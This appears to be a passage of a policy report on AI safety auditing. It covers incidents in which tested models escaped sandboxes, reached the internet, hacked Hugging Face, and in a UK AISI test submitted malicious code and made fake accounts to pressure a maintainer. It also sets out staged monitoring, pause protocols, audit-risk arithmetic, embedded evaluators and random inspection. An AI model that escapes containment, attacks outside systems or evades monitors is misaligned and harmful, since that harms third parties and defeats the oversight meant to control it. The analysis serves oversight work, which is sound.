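### When the tester supplies the internet connection

An agent can also do harm in a test without escaping. In July 2026, UK AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without its cybersecurity safeguards. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no harm resulted. The model attacked just as often when UK AISI replayed the scenario and told it that its target was a real, unrelated person.

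In this case the evaluator was a government body whose purpose is to make AI safer. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models hacked real systems in tests before release. Because there have been cases at three developers and a public institute, any list of deployment paths should include test runs. An evaluator who connects a model to the internet should plan the test as carefully as a small release, with limits on what the model can reach and someone watching who can stop it.

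### What OpenAI changed

After discovering the break-in, OpenAI paused research use of its most advanced models wherever they could run code or use tools that reached the internet. It then decided case by case what could resume. In August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold while it looked for evidence of good behaviour in smaller runs.

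The new monitoring works like the staged screening that developers use for model updates. Simple detectors check every token (a small piece of text) as the model produces it. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine the model's actions and reasoning. If the system raises its most serious alert, OpenAI expects staff to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. On 27 June, by contrast, the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it.

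OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access despite the August measures. On 28 September, OpenAI argued that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

In October, OpenAI described an offline environment for training and testing, which it had attacked with its own strongest models. The models found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be separate. The results were valuable because they gave OpenAI the chance to find the weaknesses before a model in training did. They also suggest that a developer should not rate any sandbox as certain to contain a model.

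By November, OpenAI had set out different controls for three stages. During research it mainly tries to contain models. For internal use it tests their alignment and monitors them closely, and for public release it adds protection against large-scale misuse. A model needs a review before it moves from one stage to the next, so internal use now requires a formal decision, as public release already did.

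The November policy also lets OpenAI stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. This would have made little difference by itself in July, when agents had been getting onto the internet for 11 days before the alert that led OpenAI to stop the runs. The delay was in noticing and deciding. An automatic response is more useful here, and according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a job now stops without an order if the monitor detects that a model has reached the internet.

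### The cost, and the pull of the latest incident

OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes 20% as much computing power as the inference (running of models) that it monitors. If that inference took up 30% of a company's computing power, monitoring would add about 6% to the total. The 20% figure varies a lot between types of training and testing, and it leaves out the work of moving research to more secure systems, which OpenAI says brought "great cost and delays".

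A general pause also stops safety and alignment research until its new environment is ready, even though OpenAI gave that research priority in the move. OpenAI expects other developers' models, including ones that anyone can download, to gain similar abilities soon. If so, a long pause at one company would do little to keep such abilities away from attackers, and it might delay tools that help defenders.

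A company may also prepare too thoroughly for the latest incident. Suppose the coding-agent company reads about Hugging Face and raises its estimate for the test-run route to $20 million a year. The best plan for its 12 expert-weeks now gives about five weeks each to test runs and the password leak, and two to the monitoring code. This plan prevents an expected loss of $34.7 million. If the company panicked and spent ten weeks on test runs and two on the password leak, it would prevent only about $28 million.

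The company should also lower its estimate once it has evidence that a fix works. If cutting the test environment off from the internet reduces the risk to $5 million, test runs should get just under two weeks and the password leak six and a half. Fixes can fail, as when OpenAI's models got onto the internet again in September after a summer of security improvements.

OpenAI has probably not overreacted so far. Its tests had received too little scrutiny, and the cases at other organisations suggest that the problem was not a one-off. OpenAI also moved staff to security, safety and alignment. This need not have weakened other checks if those staff had been working on making models more capable. OpenAI will have overreacted if experts end up spending a smaller share of their time on risks that have not recently made the news, such as biological weapons. It warns that future incidents may not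 resemble this one, although much of its new training targets the behaviour it saw in July.

### Does the law cover research tests?

Lawmakers can neglect the same paths as developers. Two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the break-in, two members of the US Congress introduced a bill that cites the incident and would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, developers would have to report serious events under the bill only if they happened "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". That would probably exclude the incident the bill cites. The draft predates OpenAI's disclosure, so its sponsors may not have had such a case in mind.

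In Europe, the dispute is about the existing AI Act. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) reports that some lawyers argue the Act's research exemption excludes tests of this kind. The European Commission has reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December that the Commission might open formal investigations that month.

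The case for an exemption is presumably stronger for a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release than for GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part in the attack. A research exemption makes sense for experiments that affect nobody outside the laboratory, but Hugging Face had to repair its servers and replace stolen credentials because of a test it had no part in.

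## How should outside auditors choose what to examine?

Hugging Face had no way of knowing that OpenAI was running hacking tests, or whether the sandbox would contain them. An outside auditor can check such things for the people who might be affected, but usually has less time than the developer's staff and knows less about the systems. Financial auditors similarly cannot check every transaction at a large company, and their profession has a standard way of deciding what to examine most closely.

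### The audit risk model

Audit risk is the chance that an auditor approves accounts that contain a serious error. Auditors break it down into three parts:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk.

Inherent risk is the chance that a serious error arises. Control risk is the chance that the company's own checks fail to stop it. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests miss it too. Auditors can only estimate inherent risk and control risk, but they can lower detection risk by testing more.

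Suppose an auditor wants no more than a 5% chance of overlooking a harmful change in the coding-agent company's monitoring code. To be cautious, the auditor assumes someone or something will attempt such a change, which makes the inherent risk 100%. If the company's reviewers and monitor together miss half of these changes, the control risk is 50%, and the detection risk can be at most 5% ÷ 50% = 10%. If they miss only 20%, the detection risk can be as high as 25%.

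The search formula converts these percentages into working time. At k = 0.3 per week, the auditor needs 7.7 weeks to reduce the detection risk to 10%, but only 4.6 weeks to reduce it to 25%. An auditor who didn't rely on the company's controls at all would need ten weeks.

Because good controls save the auditor a lot of work, an auditor may be too willing to believe in them. If the company claims a control risk of 20% and the true figure is 80%, an auditor who stops after 4.6 weeks has an audit risk of 80% × 25% = 20%, four times the target. Auditing standards therefore require auditors to test a control before they rely on it. In this case, the auditor could plant 30 harmless faulty changes in the review queue. If the company misses six, the best estimate of control risk is 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 39%. A cautious auditor would plan for 39%, which takes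 6.8 weeks. If the auditor planted 300 changes and the company missed 60, the upper bound would fall to about 25% and the time to 5.4 weeks.

The model fits AI less well in two respects. Multiplying the component risks is misleading if the auditor and the company share a blind spot, such as a change that an agent can hide from both. The model also assumes that more work always lowers detection risk. If 30% of harmful changes leave traces only in training records that the company will not show, no amount of work can bring detection risk below 30%. With a control risk of 50%, audit risk would then be at least 15%. A financial auditor who cannot get enough evidence has to qualify the opinion or decline to give one, and an AI auditor should do the same.

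### What counts as a serious error?

Financial auditors call an error material if it could influence the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. A common starting threshold is 5% of pre-tax profit, or $2 million for a company that earns $40 million before tax. Since several smaller errors can add up to a material one, auditors plan their tests around a lower figure, perhaps $1.5 million.

An error can also be material because of what it concerns. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had greatly sped up its research, but by less than a factor of two. Anthropic was less sure in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just below two. It thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR used one of the private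 indicators to calculate that research was 1.97 times as fast.

Anthropic's policy treats a doubling as a sign that a model has reached its threshold for automated research, so even the small difference between 1.97 and 2 matters. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. "About two" would have informed readers of the public report better than "less than two", although both were accurate.

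AI auditors have not agreed on how severe a potential harm must be to count as material. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets the threshold at thousands of casualties, while the document OpenAI wrote to comply with the law sets it at more than 50 deaths. An auditor who used the higher threshold might not look for an attack that could kill 500 people. Auditors should therefore choose a threshold before starting work and publish it with their results.

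### Safe parts, unsafe company

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed proposal for auditing AI developers. It proposes that independent experts with deep access to confidential information verify leading developers' claims about safety and security, and judge their practices against relevant standards. Several co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which carry out such assessments. They know the practical problems well, but their organisations would benefit from more demand for audits.

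The proposed audits cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, failures of information security, and harms that emerge from how people interact with AI, such as emotional dependence. Brundage and colleagues compared this list with the 300 latest entries in a public database of AI incidents. The list covered every incident except those that did not involve leading general-purpose AI or did not cause very significant harm. This check is useful, but past incidents cannot show whether the list is missing a new kind of disaster.

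The list is broader than most developers' own lists. Company policies only partly cover emotional dependence and similar harms, and the frontier AI laws in California and New York don't cover them. An auditor who checks only whether a company follows its own policy will miss whatever the policy omits.

Auditors can also choose the right risk and examine the wrong thing. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error when someone treats a partial or simplified object of study as if it were enough to judge the whole. At the coding-agent company, this could happen in several ways:

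- **The best-behaved system.** The company offers its newest customer version for audit, while its engineers still use an older one with wider credentials.
- **A different configuration.** The auditor tests the agent with a filter that the company switches off for long internal runs.
- **Safe parts in an unsafe whole.** The monitor and the reviewers each pass their tests, but the reviewers approve changes before the monitor's report arrives, the sort of fault that STPA is designed to find.

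A test configuration can make an agent look weaker, as well as safer, than it is. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, points out that a weaker model with better software around it may outperform a stronger one (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). An auditor who tests only the model could therefore underestimate what the complete agent can do.

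To avoid these errors, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the company as a whole, including its software, computing hardware and how it makes decisions. METR did this in its pilot with four developers in early 2026. It assessed each company rather than a particular model, and designed the exercise to be repeated periodically rather than at each release.

The more of a company an auditor examines, the less closely they can examine each part. Brundage and colleagues would let individual audits specialise, as long as together they cover everything. That only works if someone keeps track of what each audit leaves out. Otherwise, for example, five auditors may all test the model and none may check who can switch off the monitor.

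### Few audits look at the connections

Aviation has had audits of how parts work together since the 1960s. One condition is that evidence must come from the same level as the fault, so finding a fault in the whole system requires testing the whole system. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) cite the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, as an example of what can happen when such checks fail. Boeing had updated the control software without adequate review, and the pilots had no training in how to counter its errors.

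Davis and colleagues looked for similar audits of AI. They collected 4,259 documents, most of them from six academic databases, and found 58 about audits that examine connections beyond the model. The total included 1,443 duplicates, and the search terms were broad enough to bring in papers about using AI to audit something else, so 58 out of 4,259 is not the share of AI audits that examine these connections.

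Of the 58 documents, 65.5% propose or outline an audit method rather than apply an existing one, so there is little evidence about which methods find faults. Healthcare is the most common field, at 34.5%, followed by hiring at 12.1%. General-purpose, generative and multi-modal systems together account for only 29.3%, although a single general-purpose model may be part of millions of products.

The audits examine connections between a system's components, between the system and its surroundings, and between several systems. For the coding agent, these might be the link from the monitor to the release system, the effect of the agent's output on overworked reviewers, and messages from another company's agent. The auditors assess, for example, whether parts are compatible and whether anyone oversees them. But Davis and colleagues found few measures aimed specifically at integration risks, and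 large gaps compared with what other industries expect of an audit, such as independence.

The review appeared in August 2026, but its database searches date from November 2024, so it misses the recent growth of AI agents and all later work by outside evaluators inside AI companies. It also excludes formal standards and non-English work. It is good evidence that AI auditors neglected integration up to 2024, but not that they still do.

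### Four levels of assurance

The word "audited" can mean anything from a few days of testing to months of investigation. The public tends to think a financial audit guarantees the absence of fraud, while auditors promise much less, a long-standing problem known as the expectations gap. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves.

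At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues consider this the highest level that existing practice had reached and recommend it as a minimum for all frontier AI. At AAL-2, auditors see more confidential information, depend less on the company's statements and look at the organisation more broadly. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as the next goal for the most advanced developers. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out the possibility that the company had deceived them about anything important.

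METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models has been described as one of the first AAL-1 audits. Anthropic gave METR existing internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. Because all of this confidential evidence came from Anthropic, METR could more easily check whether the company's argument made sense than whether it left anything out.

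The levels roughly reflect how much of the company's account an auditor takes on trust. An auditor at a low level may have to accept the company's figure for control risk, while one at a higher level can test it. But an audit's level does not show whether the auditor chose the right subject. For example, an AAL-2 audit of the customer product would give the coding-agent company's board no assurance about test runs.

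### Conclusions with an expiry date

Even a correct conclusion may soon be out of date. METR published its review of Anthropic's July models on 5 November, 113 days after the date it covered. The time horizons of leading models double in about that time, so the finding that the July models posed a low risk is weak evidence about the models Anthropic had by November.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding to lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds. For the coding agent, the conditions might look like this:

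| Finding | Assumption | The finding lapses when |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers catch 80% of planted faults | They have about 12 minutes for each change | The average falls below 10 minutes |
| The agent cannot edit monitoring code | Its credentials stay the same | It gets a new credential or tool |
| The monitor reports within 30 minutes | It covers every type of session | Engineers start a new type of run |

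The company's own software can monitor all three conditions, which costs far less than another audit. Brundage and colleagues recommend automatic checks like these for things that change quickly, and occasional deep assessments of things that change slowly, such as how the company makes decisions. They also recommend extra reviews after major events, such as a new release or a serious incident. The weakness is again that the company controls the evidence. If it records the review times, the auditor needs a way to confirm that the records are complete.

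### Assessors inside the companies

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both let outside evaluators work in their offices. These evaluators are supposed to narrow the gap between what a company knows about its systems and what outsiders know. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors. Anthropic therefore lets evaluators see the information and publish their reasoned conclusions.

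Six METR employees have worked at Anthropic since October, with access to internal tools similar to that of the company's own risk teams. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, lists four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a non-profit research laboratory) and Goodfire, which studies how models work internally. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the scope of each agreement in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

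| Arrangement | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | So far, how much AI speeds up research, and Anthropic's own report on that risk | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's risk teams have | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions in preset categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine controls, and whether OpenAI could detect it | Selected models, training records, monitoring systems, approved staff | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions |
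| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model, and records from the run | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | A handful of models, selected tests, records of past runs | Results on released models only; OpenAI can request redactions |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Training runs, studied through the model's internals | Model internals | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

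METR probably has more freedom at Anthropic, because people with broad access can follow a lead without requesting each document. At OpenAI, the company and the assessors first agree on a subject. METR sets its own priorities there, but only within one training run. The largest run is a reasonable choice because it probably produces the most capable model, but a smaller run with weaker monitoring could be more dangerous.

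**Access.** Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Its staff have six weeks, starting in early December, and OpenAI decides whether to grant their requests for more access. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer pilot, with six people for four months.

Critics think OpenAI has promised more than it delivered. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that evaluators would get "employee-like access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objects that the scopes of the assessments are very narrow and that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo Research,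 Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for such work, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

The rule on employees is probably the restriction that most hinders auditors in choosing what to examine. Documents show what the company thought worth recording, whereas an engineer can tell auditors that nobody has looked at a certain log for months. An engineer who has to say this in front of the employer may well keep quiet.

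Under its terms with OpenAI, Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI keeps internal. Most of the attack on Hugging Face came from a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so these terms would have barred Transluce from publishing its findings about that model. Transluce could still have told the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which receives the full report.

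Apollo Research can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research establishes it independently. This keeps misunderstandings from informal conversations out of the published findings, but it also lets OpenAI delay awkward findings. OpenAI cannot demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, and if it refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo Research can report the refusal.

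The number of redactions is a poor measure of openness. Anthropic redacted nothing from *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which was done in October under older terms that let the company veto the whole review. But the reviewers had seen only Anthropic's internal report. In November, METR had much wider access and Anthropic had no veto, but the company redacted heavily. Readers still learned more from the November assessment, partly because METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

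### Who should set the scope?

The developer usually knows best where its systems are weak, because its staff have seen the near misses, the postponed repairs and the tests that nobody fully trusts. But a bad finding may delay a release or frighten customers, so managers have a reason to direct auditors away from these weaknesses. They can do this without lying, by offering the most polished product, describing the easiest question as the most urgent, or taking three weeks to approve a request during a six-week audit.

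How much this matters depends on how honest the company is. Suppose an auditor has six weeks to examine the coding agent's four original routes to harm, with expected annual losses of $20 million, $8 million, $3 million and $0.5 million. Only the company knows which loss belongs to which route.

| How the auditor chooses | Weeks on each route | Loss prevented ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Follows honest advice from the company | 4.5, 1.5, 0, 0 | 17.7 |
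| Ignores the company and divides time equally | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 11.4 |
| Follows misleading advice to examine data deletion | 0, 0, 6, 0 | 2.5 |

If these are the only possibilities, the auditor should follow the company's advice only when it has more than about a 59% chance of being honest. Honest advice is very useful, so an auditor who stays independent by refusing all guidance also does a worse job. The best approach is to learn what the company knows without letting it choose what to examine.

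OpenAI says its earlier outside testing was open-ended, with each team using its own methods, but within areas that the company considered important. For GPT-5, these included deception, cyberattacks and planning laboratory work. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company also published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors in September 2026. A company's list is a good starting point for an audit, but an auditor who cannot add to it will mainly find problems that the company was already prepared to discuss.

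Cotra (2026) objects on different grounds in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, arguing that talk of auditing is premature. Companies do not yet make structured safety claims that anyone can clearly confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. A financial auditor can check a claimed bank balance against the bank's records, but there is no comparable record for checking a claim that a model is trustworthy.

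OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research partly answers this objection because it lists four claims to assess. One is that models have not attempted to undermine controls during internal use. Auditors could look for counterexamples in the logs, although finding none would prove little if the logs were incomplete. Another claim, that training did not give models an incentive to undermine controls, is much harder to test. Until claims are more precise, auditors should describe much of their work as expert judgement and publish as much of the evidence as they can.

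### Remedies and what they cost

Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should define their own measures and be free to change the scope when they find something unexpected. This requires the company to show them far more than they will eventually examine, which increases the risk of leaks. One safeguard is to show the most sensitive material to only a few members of the team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. However, the rest of the team then cannot check those members' conclusions.

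An easier measure is to publish the limits of the audit. Transluce will report what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Apollo Research has a similar right to explain the conditions of its work. A refusal then makes the company somewhat less credible, and readers know which questions remain open. But they still don't know the answers, and a company that cares little about its reputation can keep refusing.

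Auditors' financial dependence on the companies they audit is harder to fix. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, two companies whose accounts turned out to be fraudulent, as warnings of what can happen when auditors get most of their income from a few large clients. Since only a few companies build the most advanced AI, any specialist auditor they pay will be in that position. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, apart from computing power, equipment and office space, so someone else has to pay its staff. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work, and notes a press report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for over $5 billion, though Goodfire reportedly declined.

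Independence also depends on personal ties. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because it has too few staff, Anthropic can withdraw its access, and some of its employees have close social ties to people at AI companies. METR discloses these ties, and in its November review it disagreed with Anthropic about whether the company's models might have crossed a threshold, which suggests that the ties have not made it subservient. The point about access is stronger, because an evaluator that expects to need the company's goodwill to keep its access may hesitate to examine the company's most sensitive system.

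Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contracts, so that companies cannot seek out a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. OpenAI's terms already include waiting periods. These rules protect independence, but they shrink an already small group of experts. An auditor who has never worked with anyone at a leading AI company may not know which records to ask for.

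A public body could solve the problem of revocable access by giving auditors a legal right to access. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors under public supervision, with a body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation, as in American financial auditing. Governments struggle to hire enough experts to do the audits themselves, but supervising auditors takes fewer people. Anthropic plans to publish its own proposal by 15 December on how governments could support the funding, access and independence of embedded evaluators.

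OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, which is sensible when a finding would help attackers. But during the delay, customers keep relying on a safeguard that the auditor knows is faulty. A fixed publication deadline would limit how long this lasts, with a longer deadline for the few flaws that are dangerous to describe.

Auditors can also find information the company does not control. According to Vadlamani and colleagues, outside researchers and users often see behaviour that does not appear in controlled tests, even though internal teams have the deepest technical access. Auditors can therefore use incident reports and customers' complaints to decide where to look, and they can also choose some targets at random.

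The coding-agent company's auditor could use most of these remedies within a six-week audit. Before reading the company's ranking, the auditor would list the worst outcomes and ask for a complete inventory of deployments, including internal use and test runs. The auditor would then ask the company to explain every large difference between the auditor's list and the company's ranking. If the company rates test runs as its smallest risk, the auditor might spend two days trying to get a message out of the test sandbox. If the company refuses to allow this, the published opinion should state that nobody outside the company has checked the sandbox.

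## How many checks should be random, and what if the ranking is gamed?

An auditor who chooses some targets at random spends less time on the ones that look most dangerous, but learns something about the rest. A company that works strictly down a ranked list gets no evidence about the targets it doesn't reach. Suppose the coding-agent company records 10,000 agent sessions a month. Software gives each session a risk score, and staff read the 200 with the highest scores. They find 30 in which the agent broke a rule, which suggests the score works, but they would miss another 49 if the agent also broke a rule in 0.5% of the other 9,800 sessions.

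The ranking can also become narrower over time. If engineers retrain the software on what staff found, they use only cases that the old score picked out. The new version will give more weight to the same warning signs, and none to signs that appear only in sessions nobody reads. Random checks of low-scoring sessions can correct this. Staff who read 200 of them would have a little under a two-in-three chance of finding at least one of the 49 cases, and a single case would show that the score misses some.

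### How many random checks find a problem

If a share q of all items has a problem, a randomly chosen item is free of it with probability 1 − q. The chance that n random items are all free of it is (1 − q)^n, so the chance of finding at least one case is

1 − (1 − q)^n.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) uses this formula to plan a new kind of check. By their own accounts, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google now have AI write at least three-quarters of their new code, and staff may approve work they don't understand. In a comprehension audit, an independent auditor picks a piece of research, such as an experiment or a change to a training method, and the people responsible for it must explain it in a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes. They can use AI to find and display files but not to answer questions. If they fail, the company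 pauses any release that depends on the work until they have fixed the problem.

| Share of work that staff don't understand | Chance that 17 random audits find a case | Audits needed for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 99% | 17 |
| 10% | 83% | 44 |
| 5% | 58% | 90 |
| 1% | 16% | 459 |

Seventeen audits per quarter are enough to notice when the people in charge no longer understand 25% of the work, but they can easily miss rarer failures. If all 17 teams pass, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 16% (with 95% confidence). The audits also give only a rough estimate of the rate. If four teams fail, the best estimate is 24%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 50%.

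The formula assumes an audit always recognises a failure. If auditors recognise only 60% of failures, 17 audits have a 94% chance of catching a 25% failure rate and a 40% chance of catching a 5% rate. The formula also assumes the picks are independent. An auditor who saves time by examining five pieces of work from one team may learn little more than they would from one, because the five are likely to pass or fail together.

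Bodkin and colleagues want auditors to choose other work because it looks risky, for example because people barely reviewed it. In their study of public AI code repositories, human reviewers in June 2026 left 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as they had on all changes in early 2024. For changes with no detected AI use, the figure was 46%. A sharp drop in comments is a reasonable cue for an audit, though a reviewer may understand a change without commenting on it.

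They recommend reporting random audits separately from those targeted at risky work. Suppose teams fail 1 of 10 random audits and 5 of 10 targeted audits. The combined failure rate of 30% doesn't measure the rate for the whole company or for its riskiest work. It will also rise next quarter if auditors get better at spotting weak teams, even if staff understand their work as well as before.

Auditors may also cancel a planned audit if their preparation suggests that the risk is low, but they have to carry out the ones they selected at random. Otherwise a busy auditor would tend to cancel the random audits that looked low-risk, and those audits test the auditor's own judgment of risk. Nobody has yet tried comprehension audits at a leading AI company, so the failure rates in the table are only illustrations.

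### Stratified sampling

A simple random sample can miss a small group entirely. Suppose 9,000 of the coding-agent company's 10,000 sessions come from customers, 900 from its own engineers and 100 from test runs. A random sample of 100 sessions has a 37% chance of including no test runs, even though they may be the most dangerous sessions.

In stratified sampling, checkers divide the items into groups, called strata, and sample at random within each one. The company might read 40 customer sessions, 30 internal sessions and 30 test runs. Every deployment path then gets some checks, and the company can assign more to the paths with the highest stakes.

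To estimate the overall rate of problems, the company must weight each group's rate by that group's share of all sessions. Suppose staff find problems in 1 of the 40 customer sessions they check (2.5%), 3 of the 30 internal sessions (10%) and 6 of the 30 test runs (20%). The estimated overall rate is 0.9 × 2.5% + 0.09 × 10% + 0.01 × 20%, or about 3.4%. This is lower than the 10% rate among the 100 checked sessions because customer sessions, which have the fewest problems, make up 90% of all sessions but only 40% of those checked.

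Choosing the groups means judging where risks differ. If problems depend on which outside firm built a test environment, dividing sessions by deployment path will not guarantee a check on each firm. A company can group the same sessions in two or three ways and make sure its sample covers every group in each grouping.

### When people know what will be checked

People may behave differently when they know which items nobody will check, though we have assumed so far that the problems don't depend on the checking. Economists and arms-control specialists study such behavior with inspection games, in which one player decides whether to break a rule and another decides whether to check.

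Suppose a team gains g by cutting corners if nobody checks, and ends up worse off by F if somebody does. If the chance of a check is p, the team's average gain from cutting corners is

(1 − p)g − pF.

This is negative, and cutting corners does not pay, when p is greater than g/(g + F).

For example, a team at the coding-agent company might save two days by approving the agent's changes without reading them. If an auditor finds out, the team loses eight days to a delayed release. The threshold is 2/(2 + 8) = 20%, so each change needs a more than 20% chance of being checked. If audits catch only half of the unread changes they check, that chance has to be more than 40%.

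Suppose the company makes 50 such changes a month and can check 12. If it always checks the 12 that rank highest, the teams soon learn that the other 38 won't be checked. For those changes p is zero, so any gain makes cutting corners worthwhile. If the company instead picks 12 of the 50 at random, every change has a 24% chance of being checked, and cutting corners is no longer worthwhile on any of them.

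The highest-ranked changes may be too important to leave to chance. The company could check the top six every time and pick six of the other 44 at random, giving each of those a 14% chance of being checked. That is too low to deter a team that would lose only eight days, but it would be enough if the loss were more than about 13 days, perhaps because a failed audit led to checks on all the team's work for the next month. Bodkin and colleagues propose similarly escalating consequences for a unit that fails repeatedly. They would not count a failure against individual staff, since people who fear for their jobs have more reason to hide what they don't know.

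Random checks deter people only if they expect the checks to continue. An auditor who decides each month whether to check will be tempted to stop once every team reads its changes, because the checks no longer turn up faults. Teams can then cut corners again without being caught. If a check takes one day and catching a fault saves 20, this auditor will think checking worthwhile only while more than 5% of changes are faulty, so the fault rate will tend to settle around 5%. A larger penalty for teams that are caught would not lower it, because the auditor would respond by checking less often. An auditor can keep faults below that level by committing in advance to a fixed rate of checks and continuing even when they find nothing.

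Real teams rarely make such exact calculations. People often skip a review because they are tired or late, and a small chance of an audit next month may not occur to them. The game is most useful as a warning against publishing a list of what nobody will check.

### Workplace inspections

Government inspectors have much more data on these questions than AI auditors do. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) oversees about 8 million workplaces and has the resources to visit less than 1% of them, according to Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024).

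One of OSHA's programmes targeted dangerous workplaces but assigned some of the inspections at random. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) used that random assignment to measure the effect of an inspection. Each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a 9% reduction.

Without the random assignment, this effect would have been hard to measure. Suppose inspectors visit every factory that has just had a very bad year. Many would have done better the next year even without an inspection, because such bad years are unusual, but the inspections would seem to have caused the improvement. With random assignment, researchers can compare inspected workplaces with similar ones that missed an inspection by chance.

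Johnson and colleagues then used machine learning to estimate that OSHA could have averted up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where a visit would prevent the most. Inspecting the workplaces with the most expected injuries would have done nearly as well. The allocation rule recommends ranking by how much a check would reduce the risk, but that is much harder to estimate than the size of the risk, and in this case ranking by size was almost as good.

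The doubling is an estimate for a policy that OSHA did not try, and it is at the upper end of what Johnson and colleagues found. OSHA also randomised only within a programme for dangerous workplaces, so the results may not apply to safer ones, which the researchers discuss in an appendix. Even so, the study is strong evidence for combining targeting with random selection, because targeting would have prevented more injuries, but the researchers could work out how to target only by using data from workplaces that OSHA had picked at random.

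Ranking also goes wrong when the people being ranked supply the data. According to the Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies*, when OSHA relies on injury rates alone, inspectors visit many firms that fully comply with the rules. They also miss some dangerous firms whose rates are low because the firms report injuries inaccurately or their working conditions have not yet caused serious harm.

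An AI developer's ranking can fail in both ways. A team that reports its near misses honestly may look more dangerous than one that reports nothing, and so attract more checks. Over time, teams learn to report less. A test environment with a faulty sandbox will also have a clean record until the first escape. Random checks help with both problems because an auditor can compare a team's reports with its logs, whatever the team's rank.

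### Tax audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has built random checks into its ranking system. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, explain that each year the IRS audits a stratified random sample of about 15,000 tax returns, almost line by line. It uses the results to estimate how much tax goes unpaid and to train a risk score. It then uses the score to help select returns for its ordinary audits, which are narrower and aim to collect money.

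The IRS does not use the ordinary audits to train this score or to estimate individuals' unpaid tax. Those audits mostly cover returns that the score already flags, so they reveal little about the kinds of underpayment it misses. The random audits show where the score is wrong and uncover new ways people underpay.

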